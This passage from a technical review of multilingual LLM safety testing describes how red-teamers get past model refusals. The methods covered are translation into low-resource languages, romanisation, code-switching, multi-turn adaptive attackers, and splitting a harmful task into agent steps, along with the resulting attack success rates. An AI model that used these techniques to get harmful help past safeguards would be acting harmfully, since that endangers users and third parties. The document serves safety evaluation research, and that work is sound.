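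Some scripts also need more bytes per letter. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and an Ethiopic letter takes three. The Amharic greeting ሰላም has three letters and takes nine bytes, while its romanised form, "selam", takes five.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted tokens in the same sentences translated into 19 African languages.

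| Language and script | Tokens per word, GPT-5 | Relative to English, GPT-5 | Relative to English, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Latin | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hausa, Latin | 1.64 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba, Latin | 2.26 | 1.85 | 2.07 |
| Amharic, Ethiopic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 2.47 |
| Bambara, N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 | 8.73 |

The number of bytes only partly explains the number of tokens. Amharic text takes the same number of bytes for both models, but Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens as the other model, probably because its vocabulary covers more Ethiopic text. N'Ko, a West African script, takes two bytes per letter but still produces the most tokens. Bambara written in Latin letters needs only 2.41 tokens per word, so the script accounts for most of the difference. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) reports that adding vocabulary to an existing model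 cut tokens per word by 46% in Tigrinya and 28% in Amharic.

A high token count does not mean that a model understands the language badly. Somide compared token counts with GPT-4o's scores on tests in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation (0.04). GPT-4o scored 59% in Amharic but only 37% in Wolof, which uses Latin letters and needs far fewer tokens.

Testers usually limit the length of an answer in tokens, which can also distort a safety test. With GPT-5's tokeniser, 512 tokens hold about 420 words of English but only 57 of Amharic. An Amharic answer may therefore stop before it reaches anything harmful, and a judge may then call it safe. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* with prompts that mixed English, Chinese and Spanish. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10% of one model's answers, and the share varied by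 6.8 percentage points between mixtures, so they raised the limit to 4,096.

### Tone marks, spelling and Unicode

Yoruba has three tones, and changing the tone can change the word. Writers mark a high tone with an acute accent and a low tone with a grave accent, and usually leave the middle tone unmarked. A dot under *e*, *o* or *s* shows a different sound. For example, *ọkọ* means husband, *ọkọ̀* means vehicle and *ọkọ́* means hoe. Without the accents and dots, all three become *oko*, which is also the correct spelling of the word for farm.

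Orife (2018), in *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text*, measured how ambiguous Yorùbá becomes without diacritics, using about a million words, mostly from an online Bible. About 85% of the words had diacritics, and 32% of the distinct spellings left after removing them could stand for two or more marked spellings. In an extreme case from Túbòsún (2026), *Yorùbá in Unicode*, the unmarked sentence *Baba mi ni oko nla* has at least 55 possible meanings in English. One is that a father moved inside a big farm. Others are obscene, because *oko* with an accent on the last letter means "penis". A safety filter could therefore mistake a question about farming for a sexual one, or the reverse.

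Gali and Muhammad (2026), in *Yo-ByT5*, report that people often leave out Yoruba diacritics on social media. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) notes that online news, including the BBC's, often omits them too. Readers usually work out the meaning from context. Test prompts with full diacritics therefore give the model information that many real messages lack.

Testers can easily measure the effect of marks by sending each prompt with and without them. Software can remove marks reliably, but restoring them is harder. Gali and Muhammad compared seven systems, and the best got about 14% of the marked words wrong. GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model, got 34% wrong. Testers who automatically add marks to collected messages will therefore change some words.

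Yoruba spelling can also vary by period and country. According to Túbòsún, a 1983 reform proposal replaced *aiyé* ("world") with *ayé*, so older and newer texts may spell the word differently. Benin has its own Yoruba alphabet, which includes the letter *ɛ*.

Words that look identical can be encoded differently. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, has a single number for *ò* but none for *ọ̀*. One keyboard may produce *ọ* followed by a grave accent, and another *ò* followed by a dot below. These do not match when a program compares them, so a filter that blocks a word in one encoding may miss it in the other.

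Normalisation solves this by converting equivalent sequences to a standard form. One form, NFC, combines letters and marks where Unicode has a single character for them, and another, NFD, separates them. Neither merges every variant. For example, some Yoruba writers put a short vertical line under a letter instead of a dot, and Unicode encodes the two as different marks. Gali and Muhammad found non-standard codes for 3.56% of the underdots in a Yoruba benchmark and corrected them before testing. Red-teamers should also keep the original text, because that is what a user would send.

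Translation tools usually produce only one script per language. Hausa has both a Latin script and an Arabic-based one called Ajami. If the tool produces only Latin text, testers need a transliteration program or someone who writes Ajami for Ajami prompts. Unicode does not include the Oduduwa script, created for Yoruba about ten years ago, so a prompt in that script can reach a model only as an image.

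### Romanised text

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested matched prompts in Bengali script, in romanised Bengali and in a mixed-language version that replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu. Six models first rated the severity of 2,049 prompts, then answered the 1,351 unsafe ones. An appropriate response was a useful answer to a merely offensive prompt, or a refusal or safe alternative for a more harmful one. The table gives percentages.

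| Measure | Bengali script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts rated safe, average | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| Appropriate responses, average | 78.3 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, offensive prompts | 84.7 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, severe prompts | 68.3 | 62.5 | 51.9 |
| Command A+, offensive prompts | 71.0 | 68.8 | 25.2 |
| Command A+, severe prompts | 83.2 | 79.0 | 71.9 |

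Romanisation had a much larger effect than mixing, but the reasons differed between models. GPT-4.1 mini handled offensive prompts equally well in all three forms, so it could evidently read romanised Bengali. Its worse responses to severe prompts therefore look like a safety failure. Command A+ did much worse on romanised offensive prompts, which suggests it often failed to understand them.

Two of the three guard models tested missed about twice as many unsafe prompts after romanisation, while Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer. Kabir and colleagues trained their own small classifier on all three forms, and it missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts. That result may not hold for real messages, because the classifier's training and test prompts came from the same six sources, and most of the safe test prompts were rewritten product reviews, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

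*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that the average attack success rate fell from 75.5% in native scripts to 41.6% in romanised text. The tasks were harmless, built from Wikipedia passages with jailbreak-style instructions added. The models had to state in a fixed format whether they would comply, and a badly formatted reply counted as an abstention. The lower rate could therefore mean that the models did not understand the romanised text or refused harmless tasks more often, so it is not evidence that they are safer when someone sends a harmful request in Latin letters.

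Romanised text can be easier for a model to understand than text in the native script. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, GPT-OSS-120B understood derogatory speech 96% of the time in romanised Bengali and 79% of the time in Bengali script. Software romanised the prompts in *BanglaShield* and *IndicJR*, probably with more consistent spelling than people use, so their results may differ from those for real messages.

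### Code-switching as a test

Many bilingual people code-switch, meaning they change languages within a conversation or a sentence. For example, the Yoruba sentence *Mo fẹ́ book flight lọ sí Abuja* ("I want to book a flight to Abuja") contains the English words "book" and "flight". *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá* (2025) lists code-switching among the features of Yoruba that language software must handle.

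Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, tested much heavier mixtures. For each of MultiJail's 315 prompts, they gave GPT-4o all ten language versions and asked it to combine them. The resulting prompts contained nearly eight languages on average, and about 21% of the tokens were English. GPT-4o also judged the models' answers. The table gives percentages for the six models with full results, out of ten tested.

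| Model | ASR, English | ASR, Javanese | ASR, mixed | Comprehension, Javanese | Comprehension, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 59.3 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 28.6 | 33.6 | 54.9 | 78.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 20.5 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 68.3 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 37.2 | 43.2 | 66.8 | 70.2 |
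| **Average** | **14.2** | **26.0** | **30.4** | **63.2** | **74.4** |

Yoo and colleagues report that mixed-language prompts produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English ones, but in the table the average attack success rate rises by 114%. Qwen's success rate for mixed prompts is also 46.7%, so they may have mistaken that rate for the average increase. Claude was the only model with a lower rate for mixed prompts than for Javanese ones. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have used the seed prompts in training, since most of them came from its own dataset.

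Mixed prompts may have a higher ASR than Javanese ones because models understand more of them. If models give harmful answers only to prompts they understand, dividing the ASR by the comprehension rate gives the share of understood prompts that received a harmful answer. This share averages about 41% for both Javanese and mixed prompts, compared with 15% for English, so mixing may not have made models more likely to answer the requests they understood. In individual models, the share was higher for mixed prompts than for Javanese in three and lower in three.

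Yoo and colleagues then varied the number of languages, using nearly 161,000 prompts. For GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the ASR rose as they added more languages and more low-resource ones. Even prompts in two languages had a higher ASR than prompts in one, which Yoo and colleagues consider relevant to everyday use. But only nine of their 45 pairs include English, and some, such as Javanese and Korean, are combinations that few people use. Separate results for pairs such as Swahili and English would be more informative about ordinary speakers.

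### Minionese: four changes to the same prompts

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared four ways of altering prompts in 18 languages: direct translation, code-switching with English, transliteration into another script, and repeated machine translation, which makes the wording drift. They took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and wrote a harmless counterpart of similar structure and length for each. They tested the resulting 55,440 prompts on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

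The effect of changing a prompt depended on the language and its script. For Hindi, the reported success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B was 15% with direct translation, 48% with repeated translation and 99% with transliteration. The effect of code-switching varied less between high- and low-resource languages. In Yoruba, code-switching attacks reached a success rate of 82% against Llama and 62% against Aya Expanse 8B.

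These figures overstate how often the models gave harmful help, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that the judge did not label a refusal. They filtered out answers that were very short or in the wrong language, but not irrelevant ones. If a small model misunderstood a Yoruba request and wrote a paragraph about something else, the answer counted as a success. Llama's 100% for directly translated Yoruba means only that it never refused. Comprehension rates for the harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts would show how many answers were relevant.

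Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so transliteration into Latin letters should change little, except perhaps by removing diacritics. Yet the reported success rate for Qwen2.5 7B in Yoruba was 75% with direct translation and 0% with transliteration. Missing diacritics might explain the difference, but a fault in the conversion seems at least as likely. The paper's examples of transliteration are in Chinese and French, so they do not show which explanation is right.

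### Are artificial mixtures realistic?

Artificial mixtures, like machine-translated prompts, are reasonable for testing what an attacker could do, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary speakers. Romanised Hindi is common online, but hardly anyone writes French in Cyrillic letters, as *Minionese* does, or uses eight languages in one sentence. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that even the two-language mixtures in *BanglaShield* do not follow the grammar of natural code-switching.

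The risk to ordinary speakers could be higher than tests with artificial language mixtures show. Models have probably seen more natural code-switching than artificial mixtures in their training text, and may understand it better. Real messages also contain slang and improvised spellings that word-by-word replacement leaves out.

Artificial prompts are more useful for finding which features of a mixture affect refusal. Zhou and colleagues split each of 190 harmful requests into two parts and translated one part at a time. With Spanish, which part was translated changed Mistral Small 4's refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points and GPT-5.4-mini's by less than two. The two parts differed in length, so the amount of translated text may explain some of the effect.

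To test ordinary use, researchers could ask bilingual speakers to rewrite each prompt twice, once as they would text it to a friend and once in a single language. They could then use software to generate a version that mixes the same two languages in similar proportions. If models respond similarly to the natural and artificial mixtures, software-generated prompts may be good enough for further tests in that language pair.

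### What a dataset should record

A label such as "Yoruba" leaves out most of these differences. Dan and colleagues treat mixed languages and mixed scripts as separate features of a prompt, since either can occur without the other. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording which parts are in which language and how much text was translated. For the sentence about a flight to Abuja, typed without marks, an entry might look like this:

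| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original text | *Mo fe book flight lo si Abuja* |
| Script | Latin |
| Spelling | Nigerian Yoruba, without tone marks or underdots |
| Unicode | Original text kept; NFC copy used for comparisons |
| Dialect | Standard Yoruba, as reported by the writer |
| Mixing | Two of six words in English (verb and object), not counting the place name |
| Source | Typed by a bilingual speaker, not generated by software |

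Testers should measure mixing as a share of words, because a share of tokens would change with the tokeniser. They can then report the ASR separately for marked and unmarked Yoruba, or for light and heavy mixing, if each group has enough prompts.

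## Testing over several turns with people and automated attackers

A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, ask for something smaller or open a new chat. A test that sends one prompt and records one answer misses these further attempts, so it may understate how often a persistent user gets harmful help. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, also reports that messages that look harmless on their own can together lead to harmful answers in a conversation. Few studies have tested multi-turn conversations in low-resource languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), for example, used single prompts in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and left longer conversations to future work.

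### How a multi-turn test works

A multi-turn test needs a goal, a limit on messages, a way of choosing each message and a rule for stopping. Suppose a chatbot has instructions not to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a tester has ten messages to get the ending out of it. The tester asks about the characters and uses each answer to choose the next question. The test ends when the chatbot names the culprit or the tester runs out of messages.

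Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's answer at turn t as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where q_t is the tester's new message and H_{t−1} is everything both sides have written so far. In a scripted test, the tester fixes all the messages in advance. In an adaptive test, the tester chooses q_t after reading H_{t−1}, so two people with the same goal will soon be having different conversations.

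An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how many messages and restarts it is allowed. *MT-JailBench* compared five attack methods in English, first with up to 50 messages per goal and then with at most ten and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of a method that can restart with new strategies fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. The rate for a method with one fixed strategy hardly changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. Most of the first method's lead therefore came from the extra messages and restarts.

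*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, says that a multi-turn study should report, among other things, the maximum number of turns, whether the tester clears the conversation between trials, and whether success means one harmful answer or a completed harmful task. It does not compare published success rates directly because studies differ on so many of these points.

### Marx and Dunaiski's scripted conversations

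Marx and Dunaiski ran single prompts and conversations in English and four African languages. They tested seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini.

The single prompts were the few that had passed the translation filter. English had the lowest attack success rate for every model, but only DeepSeek went above 10% in any language, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu. Across all models, the share of harmful answers did not differ significantly between languages (p = 0.089). With fewer than 50 prompts per language, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

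For the conversations, software sent a fixed sequence of messages, whatever the model answered. Success rates were far higher, including in English, where they ranged from 52.7% for Claude to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini, so the increase did not depend on switching to a low-resource language.

The extra turns may not fully explain the difference in results between single prompts and conversations. The two came from different datasets with different goals, and every conversation had already succeeded as an attack on some model in English. That selection probably also raised the attack success rate in English relative to the other languages.

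### What changed with human testers

Marx and Dunaiski then gave the conversations to testers who spoke English and the language being tested. Each tester corrected the machine translation of the first message, sent it, and carried on the conversation with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. They had up to five messages from the English original as a guide, but could adapt to the model's answers. They stopped after ten messages or at the first harmful answer, and labelled the conversation themselves. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the rise in percentage points calculated before rounding.

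| Language | Scripted, average of seven models | Scripted, range between models | Human testers, average | Range between testers | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 52.7–83.6 | 88.1 | 79.5–93.8 | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 60.0–78.2 | 89.4 | 86.7–91.0 | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 41.8–70.9 | 63.3 | one tester | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 21.8–58.2 | 61.7 | 29.2–78.8 | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 21.8–58.2 | 58.0 | 36.7–74.1 | 12.3 |

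The paper reports an average of 75.8% for human testers, up from 59.8%. The 59.8% is the simple average of the five languages, but the simple average for the human testers is 72.1%. The published 75.8% is probably weighted toward languages with more conversations.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had held back the attacks in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Their English results cast doubt on this, because success rose more in English, by 15.3 points, even though nobody translated the English messages. The contrast is larger relative to the room for improvement, since human testers cut the share of unsuccessful conversations by more than half in English but by only about a quarter in isiZulu and isiXhosa.

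Afrikaans also fits their explanation poorly. It had the best machine translations by all three automatic measures, so correction should have helped it least. Instead, it had the largest rise. Swahili had poorer translations and hardly improved, although that result depends on one person.

Switching to human testers changed much more than the translation. The testers could react to a refusal, which the script could not, keep going for ten messages, and decide for themselves what counted as harmful. They also tested only three of the seven models. These excluded Claude, the most resistant model in the scripted test, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable, so it is unclear which way this shifted the average. Better translation may still have helped in isiZulu and isiXhosa, but we cannot tell from this experiment how much.

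Testers could run three versions of each conversation: the machine-translated script, the same script corrected by a native speaker, and a free conversation. The difference between the first two would show the effect of translation, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of adapting. All three would need the same models, message limit and judge.

### How much depends on the tester

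The success rates of the three isiZulu testers ranged from 29% to 79%, a spread about four times the average gain from using human testers in that language. The least successful tester did much worse than the script. The paper's conclusion gives increases of 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu, which are close to the best tester's gain in each language and more than double the averages in the table.

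The two isiZulu rates match 7 successes in 24 conversations and 26 in 33. With samples this small, the testers' true rates could plausibly be 15–49% and 62–89%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Marx and Dunaiski attribute such differences partly to conversational strategy and skill. If the testers worked from different conversations, some goals may also have been easier than others. Testers also labelled their own results, so strict labelling would lower a tester's measured success rate.

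When a language has only one tester, as Swahili does here, its success rate therefore depends as much on that person as on the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, recommends that native speakers do adversarial testing and that tests cover different levels of fluency and expertise. Researchers can go further by giving several testers the same goals and publishing each person's success rate. Bilingual testers could also attempt some goals in English and others in their own language. Comparing each person's two rates would largely keep differences in skill between testers from affecting the comparison between languages.

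### MM-ART: an English attacker with a translator

Skilled testers who speak a low-resource language are scarce, so researchers have tried to automate the conversation. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, describe MM-ART, a system from Amazon in which the attacking model works only in English. It proceeds as follows:

1. The system takes an opening message in English and translates it into the target language.
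2. The target model answers in that language, and the system translates the answer into English.
3. The attacking model reads the English version of the conversation and writes the next message.
4. The system translates that message and repeats the cycle until the target has answered five times.

The system therefore keeps two copies of each conversation. The target model receives only the copy in the language being tested, while the attacker and the judge receive only the English one.

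Singhania and colleagues used nearly 1,500 opening messages to test six models in English, Spanish, French, German, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They left the two smallest models out of most of their analysis. Among the other four, the average success rate rose from 21% after one turn to 36% after five in English, and from 34% to 62% in Japanese. The widely quoted increase of 195% compares one turn in English (21%) with five turns in Japanese (62%), so it combines the effects of changing the language and adding four turns.

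A conversation counts as a success once any answer in it has been unsafe, so the success rate cannot fall as turns are added. If each English turn had been an independent try with a 21% chance of success, the rate after five turns would have been 1 − 0.79⁵, or 69%. The actual rate was much lower, at 36%, because in many conversations the model gave no unsafe answer at any turn. The rise alone does not show that a longer conversation weakens a model's refusals. A comparison with five separate opening messages on the same subject would show whether the shared history makes unsafe answers more likely.

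Attacks succeeded much less often when the target refused the opening message. This happened in 29% of conversations, and only 6.6% of these later produced an unsafe answer. The figures imply a rate of about 74% for the rest. Singhania and colleagues suggest that the refusal stays in the conversation and makes later refusals more likely. The requests refused immediately may also be the most plainly harmful ones. MM-ART never abandons a conversation that starts badly, as a person could, so its rates may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

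MM-ART also tests translation quality more directly than the African study. Singhania and colleagues compared MultiJail's human translations with machine translations of the same prompts. Success rates differed little in Italian, Arabic and Thai. In Bengali, machine translation lowered the success rate, but by less than five percentage points. This suggests that translation quality matters more in a language with less text but is not decisive. The comparison covered only the first turn, before translation errors could accumulate.

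### How errors build up

In a five-turn conversation, MM-ART translates five messages into the target language and five answers back. If each translation had a 3% chance of a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 65%.

One error can also lead to others. Suppose the attacker asks about a financial bank, but the word is mistranslated as "riverbank". The target gives a sensible answer about rivers, which looks evasive when translated into English, and the attacker may press harder, change the subject or give up. The wrong question also stays in the conversation history, where it can affect how the target interprets later messages. An adaptive attacker, unlike a script, may notice the confusion and recover by asking again, though this uses up a turn.

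Meaning can drift when text is translated repeatedly. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small language models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Facts disappeared several times as fast through Thai as through French. By the tenth round through Thai, a news report about a fined lorry driver had become one about a fined bus. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) gives an example of errors compounding over three rounds between Turkish and English.

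These experiments exaggerate the problem for red-teaming, because they retranslate the same text repeatedly, whereas MM-ART translates each message once. Dialogue still seems hard to translate well. For *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), a dataset of conversations that respond to hate speech and misinformation, annotators had to edit machine-translated dialogues substantially in every language, though Spanish and Italian needed mostly small changes and Polish and Maltese needed much deeper rewriting.

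Testers can check for this drift by having a bilingual speaker read a sample of conversations in both copies and mark the first turn where the copies differ in meaning. If the differences appear earlier in isiXhosa than in Afrikaans, drift may explain a lower success rate in isiXhosa.

### STING: an attacker that writes in the target language

The attacker can instead write directly in the target language, which removes the translator but requires a model proficient in that language. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with STING, a system for testing agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or email. One model writes a plan in English that divides a harmful task into steps. A second writes the messages in the target language, and two judges check each reply for a refusal or a completed step. The attacker uses their feedback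 to retry the step or move to the next one. An attack succeeds when the agent has completed every step.

STING tries up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns per plan, and stops at the first success. Talokar and colleagues used 44 harmful tasks, each in four wordings, with simulated tools. They compared STING with a single harmful instruction in English, giving partial credit for how much of the task the agent carried out. With STING, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.0 to 32.3, and GPT-5.1's from 24.3 to 34.1. Part of the gain comes from extra tries, because STING's score was the best of up to ten plans, while the single instruction had one try.

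The main test covered three agents in seven languages. The table gives the success rate in per cent.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Chinese | 85.2 | 46.6 | 60.2 |
| French | 89.2 | 50.6 | 64.2 |
| Ukrainian | 84.7 | 50.6 | 65.9 |
| Hindi | 83.0 | 52.8 | 65.3 |
| Urdu | 88.6 | 46.6 | 68.8 |
| Telugu | 80.1 | 49.4 | 61.4 |
| **Any of the seven** | **98.9** | **77.3** | **81.8** |

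Talokar and colleagues conclude that attack success does not consistently increase in lower-resource languages, and the table supports this. Telugu, one of the two lowest-resource languages tested, had the lowest attack success rate for Qwen and a middling one for the other agents. English was still the safest language for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, though mostly by small margins.

Final rates can hide how quickly attacks succeed, so the researchers also estimated the chance that the next plan would succeed after all earlier ones had failed. They divided this by the chance in English for the same task to get a hazard ratio, where 1 means no difference. For Gemini in Urdu, the ratio was between 1.18 and 2.08, so attacks succeeded sooner than in English. For Qwen in Telugu, it was between 0.44 and 0.74. The conversations suggest that Qwen often tried to help in Telugu but used its tools badly, so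 the low ratio doesn't show that it was more careful. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language.

The combined rates in the last row of the table are based on up to 70 plans per task, compared with ten for each language alone. Running 70 plans in English would show how much of the increase comes from the languages.

### When the attacker is weak in the language

An attacker that writes poor isiXhosa may send vague or confusing messages, miss a partial answer or fail to understand a refusal. These failures lower the success rate and make the target look safer than it is. Singhania and colleagues kept their attacker in English because its messages got worse when they prompted it in other languages.

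Talokar and colleagues found little sign of the problem in STING. When they replaced the attacker and judges with a smaller model, the partial-credit score against Qwen3-Next stayed about the same in English, Ukrainian and Telugu. When they also used a weaker model to write the plans, the average fell from about 70 to 59. Writing the plans in French, Hindi or Telugu instead of English changed the score by at most 2.2 points. The quality of the plan seems to have mattered more than its language or the attacker's fluency.

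That result may not extend to languages the attacker barely knows, because even the smaller model evidently wrote usable Telugu. The Telugu messages also seem to have differed from the others. The researchers used embeddings to measure how close each message was in meaning to the English one for the same step, and the average similarity was 0.75 in French but 0.51 in Telugu. The attacker may have drifted from the plan, or the embedding model may represent Telugu poorly. Telugu speakers could check by reading the messages.

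Talokar and colleagues also gave the agents harmless tasks and found similar performance in all seven languages. Those tasks were single prompts, so they tested the agents' ability but not the attacker's. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine languages, including Swahili, but it also had no attacker to assess because each run used one task prompt.

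A better check would give the attacker harmless goals that take several turns, such as getting an agent to plan a bus journey and email the timetable to a friend. Suppose the attacker managed this in three messages in English but usually failed in isiXhosa, even though the agent can do the task when a native speaker asks. A low attack success rate in isiXhosa would then be little evidence of how well the agent's safeguards work.

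## Judging answers and detecting failures to understand

After a model answers the prompts, someone has to decide which answers are harmful and why the others are not. A harmless answer in Yoruba may be a refusal, a misunderstanding or a single word repeated, and only a refusal is evidence that the safeguards worked.

### Who judges the answers

Testers can have the answers judged by native speakers, by a model that reads the target language, or by an English-reading judge after translation. Native speakers are the most likely to notice a local slur, but they cost more and are hard to find for some languages. A model judge may be no better at reading Igbo than the model being tested. Translation lets testers use judges that work well in English, but it can change the meaning of an answer.

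Testers usually measure how well two judges agree with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of answers that both judges label the same way, and P_e is the share they would label the same way by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.60 as substantial agreement. The correction for chance matters because in many safety tests most answers are safe. Two judges who each label a random 5% of answers harmful will still agree on about 90% of all answers.

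Kappa becomes unstable when harmful answers are very rare. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, by Anyanwu and colleagues, two Yoruba speakers labeled about 120 answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B model, and kappa for harm was 0.66. A single disagreement would produce that value if one annotator marked one answer as harmful and the other marked that answer and one more.

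A low kappa can also reveal a problem that raw agreement hides. Zhou and colleagues found that two model judges agreed on 99.2% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, but kappa was only 0.08. One judge found 5 harmful answers among 2,691 and the other found 19, but they had only one answer in common. Testers should therefore publish the counts as well as kappa.

### How reliable model judges are

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy used GPT-4o to score answers for harm from 1 to 5. Three graduate students, native speakers of English, Chinese and Hindi respectively, each scored 400 answers in their own language. They gave the same score as GPT-4o for 85% of the English answers, 81% of the Chinese and 78% of the Hindi. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was between 0.72 and 0.75 in all three languages.

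No native speaker checked the labels in the four low-resource languages. The researchers translated samples of answers into English with NLLB and had GPT-4o judge them again, and they had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge other samples in the original language. The table shows how often each check agreed with GPT-4o's first label, counting scores of 3 or more as harmful.

| Language | Agreement after translation | Harmful, original → translated | Agreement with Gemini | Kappa with Gemini |
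|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 72.4% | 46.6% → 57.1% | 80.1% | 0.61 |
| Swahili | 83.1% | 51.4% → 58.8% | 86.4% | 0.73 |
| Lao | 82.7% | 49.3% → 58.7% | 72.7% | 0.49 |
| Haitian Creole | 94.7% | 48.7% → 51.3% | 84.9% | 0.70 |

GPT-4o found more harm in the translations than in the originals, which suggests that its first judgments were too lenient. But Gemini found less harm than GPT-4o in all four languages, which suggests that GPT-4o was too strict. Translation may have exposed harm that GPT-4o missed in Igbo, or NLLB may have turned broken Igbo into fluent and more useful English. Someone who reads Igbo would have to determine which happened.

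The choice of translation system also affects the labels. When the researchers translated the same Igbo answers with NLLB and with Microsoft's service, GPT-4o labeled the two versions differently 27% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues compared three model judges (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 945 answers in each of ten languages. Agreement among the judges, measured by kappa, was lowest in Javanese (0.66) and Bengali (0.68), compared with 0.78 in English and 0.80 in Korean. Two of the researchers also helped check GPT-5.2 against two sets of human labels. Its average kappa with the two sets was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese, 0.73 in Bengali and 1.00 in Swahili.

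The Swahili result comes from only 30 answers, which the evaluators read through Google Translate, as they did for every language except English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali. GPT-5.2 therefore agreed with people who had read a translation, and a Swahili speaker might have judged the answers differently.

Model judges also match human labels more closely on refusal than on harm. Zhou and colleagues had two people label 185 answers to their mixed-language prompts, then settled the disagreements. Two model judges' agreement with these labels, measured by kappa, was 0.92 and 0.95 for refusal but 0.78 and 0.76 for harmful help. Most refusals are easy to recognise, but judging harm requires deciding whether the details in an answer would be of any use.

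The ASR can therefore depend heavily on the judge. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, replacing one model judge with another raised the share of answers judged harmful from 6.4% to 17.4%. The estimated effect of translating part of a prompt changed much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points, because each judge applied its own standard to both versions.

A comparison between languages loses that protection if the judge makes different errors in each. Suppose that a share p of the answers is truly harmful, and that the judge flags a share s of the harmful answers and a share f of the safe ones. Then

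observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Let the true rate be 10% in both English and Igbo. A judge that flags 95% of harmful English answers and 2% of safe ones reports 11.3%. If it flags 80% and 10% in Igbo, it reports 17%, and a gap of almost six points appears between two equally safe languages. Testers can correct for this by having native speakers label a random sample in each language, estimating s and f from it, and solving for p:

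p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

### The Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin study

Anyanwu and colleagues relied on native speakers to judge answers because they did not trust model judges in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares many words with English. All 400 of their prompts began in English, with 100 each on hate and abuse, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and stereotypes. They adapted 172 from existing collections, replacing general references with Nigerian ones, and wrote the other 228 about Nigerian situations such as political falsehoods on WhatsApp. A Yoruba linguist corrected Google Translate's version of each prompt, and a native Pidgin speaker translated the prompts without machine help.

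Six models answered every prompt in all three languages. Two native speakers per language labelled a 30% sample of the 7,200 answers, or about 120 for each model in each language. They recorded whether each answer was harmful, whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt, and whether it was helpful, meaning that it engaged with the request, even if the answer was harmful. Software flagged likely refusals by their wording, and the annotators confirmed them. Another reviewer settled the 341 disagreements.

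Agreement between the two annotators (kappa) was between 0.64 and 1.00 for every model, language and label. It was 1.00 for all refusal labels, but both annotators started from the same software flags, so they may have missed the same refusals.

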